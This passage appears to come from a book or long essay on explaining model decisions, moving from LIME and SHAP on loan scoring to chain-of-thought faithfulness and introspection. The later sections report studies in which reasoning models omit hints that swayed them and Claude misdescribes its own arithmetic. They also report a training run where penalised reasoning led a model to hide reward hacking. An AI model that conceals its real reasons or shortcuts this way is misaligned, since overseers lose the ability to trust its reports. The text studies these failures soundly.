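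*LIME*, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear formula to the results, with the closest copies counting most. The weights of the small formula are the explanation. On the lender's formula, LIME would recover the weights 2, −3 and 1. On the 500 trees, it would estimate how the share of votes for approval rises or falls with each fact near this applicant. The small formula may be badly wrong for applicants less like this one, and whoever runs the program chooses how much the copies vary.

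*SHAP*, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides the score among the inputs. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among players who earned them together. Suppose that the lender's applicants have an average income of 50,000, one missed payment and three years in the job. The average score is 2 × 5 − 3 × 1 + 3 = 10, so this applicant is 7 points below it. SHAP divides those 7 points as follows:

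income: 2 × (4 − 5) = −2

missed payments: −3 × (2 − 1) = −3

years in job: 1 × (1 − 3) = −2

The contributions lead from the average to the applicant's score: 10 − 2 − 3 − 2 = 3.

SHAP needs a longer procedure for models that aren't linear. It starts with typical values, replaces them with the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. The changes can depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over every possible order. Three inputs have six orders, but twenty have more than two quintillion, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample of orders.

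For an applicant with an income of 40,000, SHAP gives income a contribution of −2, while LIME gives it a weight of +2. Both are correct. SHAP's figure means that this income lowered the score by two points compared with an average income, and LIME's means that each further 10,000 would add two points. Compared with no income, the 40,000 added eight points. How much the income mattered therefore depends on what it is compared with.

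### When one input changes the effect of another

Suppose the lender comes to believe that missed payments are a worse sign in people who earn more, since they could have afforded to pay. It changes the formula to

new score = old score − 3 × (income − 4) × (missed payments − 1)

The extra term is zero for this applicant, whose income is 4, and for a typical applicant with one missed payment, so their scores are still 3 and 10. But the effect of income now depends on the number of missed payments. Another 10,000 still adds two points for someone with one missed payment, but for someone with two, the extra term also takes away three, so the score falls by one.

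The score change at each SHAP step now depends on the order in which the program replaces the values. If it replaces income first, the score falls by 2 for income and then by 3 for missed payments. If it replaces missed payments first, while income is still at 5, the score falls by 6 and then rises by 1 when income drops to 4. Averaged over the two orders, the changes are −0.5 for income and −4.5 for missed payments.

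| | Income | Missed payments | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, original formula | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| SHAP, new formula | −0.5 | −4.5 | −2 |
| LIME, original formula | +2 | −3 | +1 |
| LIME, new formula | −1 | −3 | +1 |
| Change that brings approval by itself, original formula | 10,000 more | one fewer | two more |
| Change that brings approval by itself, new formula | 20,000 less | one fewer | two more |

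Another 10,000 in income would lower the applicant's score from 3 to 2. LIME's −1 gives the right direction, but an applicant who saw SHAP's −0.5 would probably conclude that a slightly higher income would have helped. The two methods therefore suggest opposite advice, even though both give income a negative number.

The counterfactual search gives the oddest result, that a pay cut of 20,000 would have got the applicant the loan. This is useless as advice but true of the model, and an auditor who saw it would know the formula needed fixing.

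SHAP's arithmetic is correct, but its figure averages over two situations, and in one of them the person has a single missed payment, unlike this applicant. The figure also depends on who counts as typical. Income's contribution would be +0.5 if typical applicants earned 30,000, but zero if they earned 40,000, even though this applicant's score would still change with income.

One remedy is to give inputs that work together a single number of points. Income and missed payments jointly took 5 points off the score, whichever the program replaces first. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that contributions from groups of inputs can represent some extremely simple functions, with just one group of correlated inputs, that contributions from single inputs cannot. But an applicant who is told "your income and your payment record together" has little idea which to change.

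### Conflicting explanations in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. By disagreement they meant that the methods picked out different inputs as the most important, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Almost none compared the sizes of the scores, because they knew that LIME and SHAP measure different things.

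Even the signs can be misleading, as they were for income under both of the lender's formulas. Some versions of LIME reduce this problem by reporting the effect of a condition, such as "income below 45,000", which is easier to compare with a SHAP contribution.

One data scientist had seen two explanations of the same loan decision, one in which bankruptcy counted towards refusing the loan and another in which it counted against refusing it. The data scientist said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. That is a sensible view of the model, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. Anyone who judged an explanation's faithfulness by its plausibility would fail to notice a model that really did reward bankruptcy.

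Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often gave conflicting explanations, for both simple models and deep networks. When the researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, in 86 per cent of responses the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to choose.

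*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests making agreement between explanation methods part of training, so that developers can choose how much the methods disagree about the finished model. This could help if it produces models that are easier to explain. But agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is true to the model, since two methods with the same flaw can give the same wrong explanation.

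### What contributions reveal about the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP's trouble with income is not confined to odd formulas. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties:

- *Completeness* means that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output.
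- *Linearity* means that if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, then each input's contribution is the same as if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and *integrated gradients* have both properties. Integrated gradients is a common method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

Take any two ways in which the output might respond to one input near the applicant, such as rising with income and falling with income. Someone tries to tell which is true using only the contributions. For each kind of model, consider the lowest chance that this person's rule gives the right answer, whichever model of that kind it happens to be. Statisticians call these two guaranteed chances the rule's specificity and sensitivity. The theorem is that

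specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

So if a rule has at least a 70 per cent chance of recognising any model in which the score falls with income, it can't guarantee more than a 30 per cent chance of recognising one in which the score rises. A person who ignored the contributions and said "falls" 70 per cent of the time would do just as well.

The theorem requires the class of possible models to include models with either of the two behaviours near the applicant and simple, connected straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this. Some of the cases in the average must also lie outside the applicant's neighbourhood.

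A model with income as its only input shows why the theorem holds. Completeness requires income's contribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score, which is 3 − 10 = −7. Suppose the lender changes the model only for people who earn more than 100,000, until the average score is 3. The contribution becomes zero, although nothing has changed for this applicant or for anyone with a similar income. The lender could produce any contribution by changing the model for people whose incomes are far from the applicant's.

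SHAP contributions alone can't justify a conclusion about what would happen if an input changed, unless the user knows something more about the model. For example, someone who knows that the model is linear can divide income's contribution of −2 by its distance from the average, −1, to recover the weight of 2. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the lender's 500 trees, because their output changes in jumps, but the example with income alone applies to them too.

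A method that fails for some possible models might still work for real ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For one family of very simple curves, with a single input and one random coefficient, they prove that the contribution has the opposite sign to the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of which was about credit approval. For each input, they asked whether raising or lowering it would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing on almost every dataset. On data in tables, LIME and the model's plain slope sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing.

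They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. In one example, a user wants to know whether changing ten inputs by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 runs would detect such a shift in the output more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms.

A computer could run the 500 trees that often in seconds. The guarantee assumes that the output can't jump. The trees' output does jump, but only at the thresholds in their questions, so the lender can learn exactly how one input affects one applicant by trying a single value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds. This is a counterfactual search, and it gives better grounds for advice about income than any contribution could.

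### The shortest reason that settles a decision

Applicants who ask "why?" may want to know both what would have changed the decision and which facts about them were enough to settle it, whatever else was true. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) call such a set of facts a *sufficient reason*. They imagine a journal whose program rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. If that is a sufficient reason, the program would reject any paper with those two features.

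A decision can have a huge number of sufficient reasons. Suppose another lender asks 20 yes-or-no questions and approves anyone with at least 11 yeses. For someone who answers "no" every time, any ten of the noes are a sufficient reason for refusal, because even ten yeses on the other questions would be too few. Nine noes are not enough, so this applicant has 184,756 different shortest reasons, all equally true. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that in the worst case the number of such reasons grows roughly in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n, where n is the number of inputs.

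Finding even one shortest reason can be hard. The table gives the exact results for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. The first two rows come from Barceló and colleagues, and the last from Bassan and colleagues.

| Is there a set of at most k inputs that... | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| would reverse this decision if they changed? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
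| settles this decision, whatever the other inputs are? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| settles every decision the model makes? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the time a computer needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which usually means it can handle large models. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no method can find one in polynomial time for every model. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check evidence that the answer is no, and experts consider these problems just as intractable. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. For a neural network, even checking whether a proposed set of inputs settles one decision is coNP-complete, and there may be exponentially many sets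 to check.

These results support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks, at least for single decisions. But they also mean that the shortest reason can be hard to find for a tree, the model that people can follow most easily. For a linear model, a program can rank the facts by how far changing each one could push the model toward a different decision, then add them to the reason in that order until changing the rest couldn't reverse the decision. A tree has no such ranking, so a program may have to try very many combinations of facts. The lender's 500 trees are no easier in general, since 500 copies of one tree would vote exactly as that tree does.

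When an explanation has to cover the whole model instead of one decision, trees become easier to explain than linear models. A set of inputs that settles every decision has to contain every input that ever makes a difference. Bassan and colleagues prove that each model has exactly one such set with no unnecessary inputs, so a program doesn't have to choose among exponentially many. This makes the set easy to find for trees and less hard to find for neural networks, where a program could find it by calling a network-checking tool about once per input.

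Even in a linear model, it can be hard to tell whether an input could ever change a decision, because an input can have a nonzero weight and never matter. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 9 points, and three facts are worth 4, 6 and 10 points while a fourth is worth 1. The first three can add up to 0, 4, 6, 10, 14, 16 or 20. The fourth could make a difference only if they added up to 8, which they never do. With a hundred facts and long, irregular weights, no known method is always quick. An auditor who wants to know whether a protected characteristic could ever change a decision faces the same problem. The check is quick for scorecards with small whole-number points, because a computer can list every possible total.

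These results concern worst cases, and they measure a computer's work, not a person's. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. A lender may also not need the shortest reason. A program can start with all the facts and drop them one at a time, as long as the remaining facts still settle the decision. For a single tree, this quickly produces a true reason with no unnecessary facts. But dropping the facts in a different order may produce a different reason, so someone still has to choose which one to give the applicant.

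### Do explanations help people decide?

A faithful explanation may not be very useful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's utility, or how much it helps people achieve a goal, from its faithfulness and its plausibility. Researchers have mostly measured utility by testing whether people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice.

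Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with loan applications in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*. Each of 179 people judged four applications with the help of a model's predictions, and two of the four predictions were wrong. They decided once, saw an explanation and decided again. Counterfactual explanations raised the average number of correct decisions out of four by 0.31, which was statistically significant. The gain was about 0.2 with LIME and close to zero with if-then rules, and neither was significant.

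This is only weak evidence that counterfactuals work better than LIME. The researchers tested each group's improvement separately, not the difference between groups. Everyone saw an explanation before deciding again, so part of the gain may have come from reconsidering. People also agreed with the model in more than three of the four cases on average, although the model was right in only two.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) point out in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation can't add any information about the applicant, because a program computes it from the application and the model's output. Someone who had the whole application and reasoned perfectly would gain nothing from the explanation, so explanations can help only because people don't make full use of the facts they have.

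Guo and colleagues re-analysed two earlier experiments to see how much room there was for explanations to improve people's decisions. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they were bad at without help. Highlighting the words that LIME identified as important raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, and the effects of explanations ranged from a 2-point loss to a 1-point gain. Guo and colleagues calculate that most of these explanations added almost nothing to what people's own judgements already captured, so a pilot study without explanations could have predicted the result.

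The hotel review experiment also tested random highlights. These raised accuracy by 7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 10, which overlaps with the interval of 7 to 13 for LIME's highlights. Much of the benefit of LIME's highlights may therefore have been unrelated to any information they gave about the model. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully or more willing to accept the AI's answer. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's point that an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

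People may not even read explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw how much each fact had mattered, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or sentences.

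In one task, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling people to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 per cent missed it. This hidden test was harsh because the AI agreed with everyone's first choice in that task, and people spent only about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Still, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 45 per cent of all cases. Overall, the AI's help raised their accuracy from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent. They would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion, since the AI was right 73 per cent of the time.

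When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their minds in 48 per cent of cases where it was right and 34 per cent where it was wrong. The form of the explanation affected this considerably, though every form contained the same information. Explanations written in sentences multiplied the odds that people would change their minds by about 6.5, and bar charts by about 4.9, though both estimates are very uncertain. People with no experience of AI who read sentences switched 77 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong. The text persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad, which is the danger Winter and colleagues had in mind. Those with experience of AI did better, switching 51 per cent of the time when it was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong.

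Reviews of many experiments at once give a mixed picture. A 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same studies and took into account whether people learned the correct answer after each case. They compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI:

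| Studies with explanations | Number of results | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (standard deviations) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback on the correct answer | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback on the correct answer | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

People plausibly need feedback to learn which explanations go with good advice, but no study in the review randomly assigned who got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. It is also hard for loan officers to learn this way, because it can take years to find out whether a borrower repays, and nobody finds out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

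The newest meta-analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and the advantage was larger when the AI gave an explanation. The researchers call the finding about explanations exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

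The two reviews also used different comparisons. Berger and colleagues compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, while *AutoAnalysis* found that explanations brought an improvement over people alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues used the stricter comparison, which was possible for 171 results, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. Both findings would make sense if explanations mainly encourage people to follow the AI. Where the AI is better than they are, people who follow it more often will do better than those who work alone, but they won't catch the AI's mistakes.

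## Are the reasons that language models give the ones that moved them?

In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people changed their minds most often when the AI explained itself in sentences, even if the AI was wrong. Language models explain nearly everything in sentences. A language model assessing a loan application can quickly write a sensible paragraph about income and missed payments, whatever led to its decision. Winter and colleagues' warning about convincing but false arguments therefore applies to language models even when nobody requires them to give reasons.

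### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

A language model calculates each token from all the text so far, so the reasons it writes can affect its answer only if it writes them first. Suppose the model writes "two missed payments and a modest income, so the risk is high" and then "refuse". It calculates the word "refuse" from text that includes those reasons. Researchers call reasons written before the answer a *chain of thought*, and developers train *reasoning models* to write a long one before they answer.

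If the model writes "refuse" first and someone then asks why, the explanation comes too late to have affected the decision. Unlike the lender's system, which uses trees for the decision and a separate program for the letter, the same network produces both the decision and the explanation, but in separate calculations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates such an explanation like any other text, without access to information about how it made its prediction. Asking for reasons can also change the decision, so a lender that asks for "a decision and your reasons" may get different decisions from one that asks only for a decision.

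Reasons that a model writes before its answer may not be the ones that produced it either. The model's internal calculations might already favour "refuse" by the time it has processed the application, and the written reasoning might just lead up to that answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing out its reasoning long after its answer is fixed.

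### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a wrong explanation that most readers would accept. Researchers asked the company's model Claude to add 36 and 59, and used a method that traces part of a network's calculation to see how it reached 95. They found two paths working in parallel:

- One path estimated roughly how large the sum was.
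- The other worked out the last digit exactly. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The model then combined the two results. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one that ends in 5, so if the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer has to be 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct, but the researchers had found the model using a different one. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic from explanations that people have written, but have to develop their own way of doing it during training.

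The explanation was partly right, since both methods get the last digit from 6 and 9. But someone who believed it would have the wrong idea of how the model might fail. A child who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, while a model that estimates the sum poorly could get 105 as easily as 85.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) compares models' false explanations with human confabulation, but warns against thinking of the models as people. The researchers could check Claude's explanation only because they had traced its calculation, which was a very simple sum.

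Anthropic also found a mismatch in reasoning written before an answer. When researchers gave Claude a hard maths problem and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to the suggested number, though the written result looked like an ordinary calculation.

### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Researchers can also test written reasoning without looking inside the model. The usual test has four steps:

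1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to one of the wrong answers.
3. If the model switches to that answer, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete.

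Young then tested 12 newer and older reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning openly depended on the hint in 70 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a poor guide to the rate, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56 and 81 per cent.

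Young also checked the reasoning in another way, by searching it for telling words such as "professor". If there were none, three other language models voted on whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The two checks gave quite different results:

| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the word search and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
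| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The difference is largest for the professor's opinion. Reasoning that mentions the opinion and then argues for the same answer on other grounds would pass the word search, but might not satisfy a judge looking for signs that the opinion determined the answer. The mention is enough for a reader who wants to know what the model had been told, but not for one who wants to know why it chose the answer.

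DeepSeek-R1's results also depend heavily on the test. Chen and colleagues found that it acknowledged hints 39 per cent of the time, while Young found 75 per cent. Young attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that it described a cue's influence 59 per cent of the time. We therefore can't treat any single percentage as the rate at which a model gives its real reasons. Comparisons within one study are more informative. In Chua and Evans's study, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model described the cue's influence only 7 per cent of the time, compared with R1's 59 per cent.

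One weakness of these tests is that some answers might have changed even without the hint, in which case it would be accurate for the reasoning to leave the hint out. Another is that Young's hints all point to wrong answers. Young mentions a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 95 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. If other models behave like this, tests with misleading hints will overestimate how often they acknowledge helpful ones.

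People who see only the final answer learn much less. In Young's study, words referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93 per cent of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress this in their answers. But the models may have left out the hint because they were instructed to select exactly one option, and a bare answer includes no reasons at all. In either case, a loan applicant who receives only the answer would not learn what influenced it.

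The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' responses to ordinary questions. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked whether the second is longer than the first, with a different line of reasoning each time. At least one of these arguments is wrong, and the change in reasoning suggests that neither produced the answer. Reasoning models generally did better on this test too, but they weren't entirely faithful.

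Even a low rate of acknowledgement can be useful to an auditor. Suppose a biased instruction affects many of a lender's decisions but appears in the model's stated reasoning for only 25 per cent of them, independently each time. The chance that it is missing from the reasoning for all of ten affected decisions is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent, so an auditor who read all ten would probably find it. An applicant, who sees only one decision, probably would not. The auditor has no such advantage with influences that never appear in the reasoning.

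### What happened when training penalised the reasoning

Developers who find bad reasoning may be tempted to train the model not to write it. Google did something like this by accident in a small training run and described the results in October 2026. In *reinforcement learning*, developers reward a model for outputs that pass some check. Sometimes the model passes the check by a shortcut that doesn't do the task as intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also applied to its written reasoning.

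Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for its newest model at the time. The model used words related to shortcuts 61 per cent less often, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the signs rose in line with the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 89 and left out 11. By the end there would have been 126, of which it mentioned about 80 and left out about 46. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the number mentioned would have fallen by only about a tenth. The 61 per cent fall in vocabulary therefore exaggerates how much had disappeared from view. It also did not mean that the model was behaving better.

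In a comparable run at Google, the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Google took this as evidence that the penalty on the reasoning had caused the fall in the other run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

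This was one small run that contributed to no released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other runs. The direction of the result is still a concern for anyone who wants models to give acceptable reasons. If a lender rewarded a model for reasoning that never mentioned an applicant's neighbourhood, the model might stop mentioning the neighbourhood but still rely on it.

### When the answer depends on the written steps

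On some tasks, a model's written reasoning is part of how it reaches the answer, because it can hardly get there without writing out the steps. A typical network calculates each token in a fixed number of layers, which is enough to add 36 and 59. Multiplying two long numbers may require more successive steps than there are layers, so the model has to write down intermediate results and use them to calculate later tokens.

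Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning led to its answer by interfering with that reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it, then checked whether the answer changed. If an added mistake makes no difference, the model was getting its answer some other way. As Young reports, the effect varied substantially between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning, observed what the model wrote next, and found that the causal role of the steps depended on the task's difficulty. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning to be generally faithful when the model needs it to do well.

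This helps someone checking a long calculation more than it helps a loan applicant. A language model can probably decide to refuse a short application without writing anything, so its written reasons may have little to do with the decision. Even when a model needs to write out its steps, they may be incomplete. It might need to write out its arithmetic and still omit the hint that made it choose one method over another. Levy and colleagues argue that a chain of thought may be better described as an "externalized computational state", a place to store results, than as an attempt to communicate.

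Written reasoning steps will also matter less if models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps.

One way to make sure that a model's stated steps produce its answer is to have the model write them as a program and let an ordinary computer run it. Lyu and colleagues proposed this for questions that the model can translate into code. If a model wrote out the lender's formula and a computer used it to calculate a score of 3, the score would come from that formula. The program wouldn't explain why the model chose the formula, and Young notes that the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that can't be translated into code.

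### What models can report about their own workings

A model that often gives false reasons might still be able to give true ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by changing a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed anything. In one case, Lindsey made a pattern for "all caps" by recording the model's activity on text in capital letters and subtracting its activity on a control text. When Lindsey added this pattern to Claude Opus 4.1's activity as it processed an unrelated question, the model reported an injected thought about loudness or shouting.

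The model reported this before the pattern had affected its text in a way that could have revealed it. But Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models in the study, detected and named the injected concept only about 20 per cent of the time, even when Lindsey chose the best layer and strength for the injection. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm" and that other details in the models' reports may be made up.

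Lindsey also tested explanations that come after an answer by putting the word "bread" into Claude's response where it made no sense, then asking about it. The model described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also added a "bread" pattern to the model's earlier internal activity, it accepted the word as intended. Its account of the word therefore depended partly on earlier calculations, not just on the visible text. This counts against a strong version of the argument in *From Plausible to Actionable*, though having some access to earlier calculations is much less than being able to explain a decision.

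Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that results like these show models monitoring themselves. A model might detect that something is odd without detecting that anyone has changed its internal activity. They added a condition in which only the prompt's wording pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in this condition too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two cases. Claude might do better, but people outside Anthropic couldn't run the same test on it.

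Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own internal activity. A simple classifier that had only the words of the input did just as well, so the models' success did not require inside knowledge, though it had seemed to. When the researchers scrambled the labels so that they no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the most common label.

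Other tests give conflicting results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations. This model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even though the second was trained on records of the first one's behaviour. In a study by Song and colleagues, however, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

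Knowing what one would do is also different from knowing why. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar distinction between accurately reporting information and accurately explaining something with it. A model might correctly report that its calculations used an applicant's job tenure, but wrongly add that this was the reason for the refusal.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing reasons. It used much the same method as Morris and colleagues' study of people choosing homes, and Adam Morris worked on both.

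Plunkett and colleagues first gave two OpenAI models new preferences. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and assigned each one random weights for five attributes. Macbeth might strongly prefer low ceilings, so common sense was no help. The models trained on 50 of each chooser's decisions without ever seeing the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights that the models actually used from a new set of choices, and separately asked the models to report their weights. The table gives the correlations:

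| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned weights and the weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and reports from the original model, which had not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and the trained model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after extra training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports on preferences the researchers had not instilled, before the extra training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
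| The same, after the extra training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The last two rows are the most encouraging, because they suggest that the training improved the models' reports in general and didn't just teach them the answers for Macbeth and the others. Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' results with the correlation of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people choosing homes. The comparison is loose, since the people reported on nine attributes instead of five and weren't trained to report accurately.

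The study also lacks the comparison with outside observers that made the evidence about people persuasive. Plunkett and colleagues compared the trained models only with versions that had not been trained on the choices, so an outsider with the same records might have done just as well. They acknowledge that the models may not have introspected, because training on the choices could have taught them to report the right weights as a side effect.

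For a lender, it may not matter how a model arrives at an accurate report of its reasons. The lender could have the model choose between several dozen pairs of invented applications, then work out the weights that best fit its choices and compare them with the reasons in its letters. This would expose a model whose letters cite short job tenure when its decisions depend mostly on income. It wouldn't reveal the influence of anything the lender hadn't varied, such as applicants' names.

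## Can a large model be described in parts that people understand?

An auditor who could read a network's internal parts might discover that applicants' names affect its decisions without having thought to test for it. This is one attraction of the reverse-engineering programme that Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020. Researchers have since explained a few very small networks almost completely, and have traced parts of the calculation behind individual answers in large ones.

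### Features, circuits and interventions

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers that record how active its neurons are. Trying to understand a language model by working out what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this is partly due to *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them.

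Two neurons are enough to represent three concepts. Suppose a missed payment gives the neurons the values (1, 0), a bankruptcy gives them (−0.5, 0.87) and a job loss gives them (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, so no sensible label fits it. But as directions on a graph, the three pairs of values are 120 degrees apart, and later layers can use the direction to tell the concepts apart. If an applicant has all three problems, the values cancel out to (0, 0), the same as for an applicant with none. The arrangement therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together.

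A feature is usually a direction in a network's activity rather than a single neuron, and a circuit connects earlier features to later ones. A direction might track bankruptcies reliably without affecting the network's decision, so researchers test a circuit by removing or replacing a feature and checking whether the output changes as expected.

### A network that adds by turning circles

The best-known success is a network that adds whole numbers on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock 70 + 60 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It eventually got nearly all the others right too, so it had learned more than a list of answers. It has a single layer and more than 220,000 parameters, but its method takes only a few lines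 to describe:

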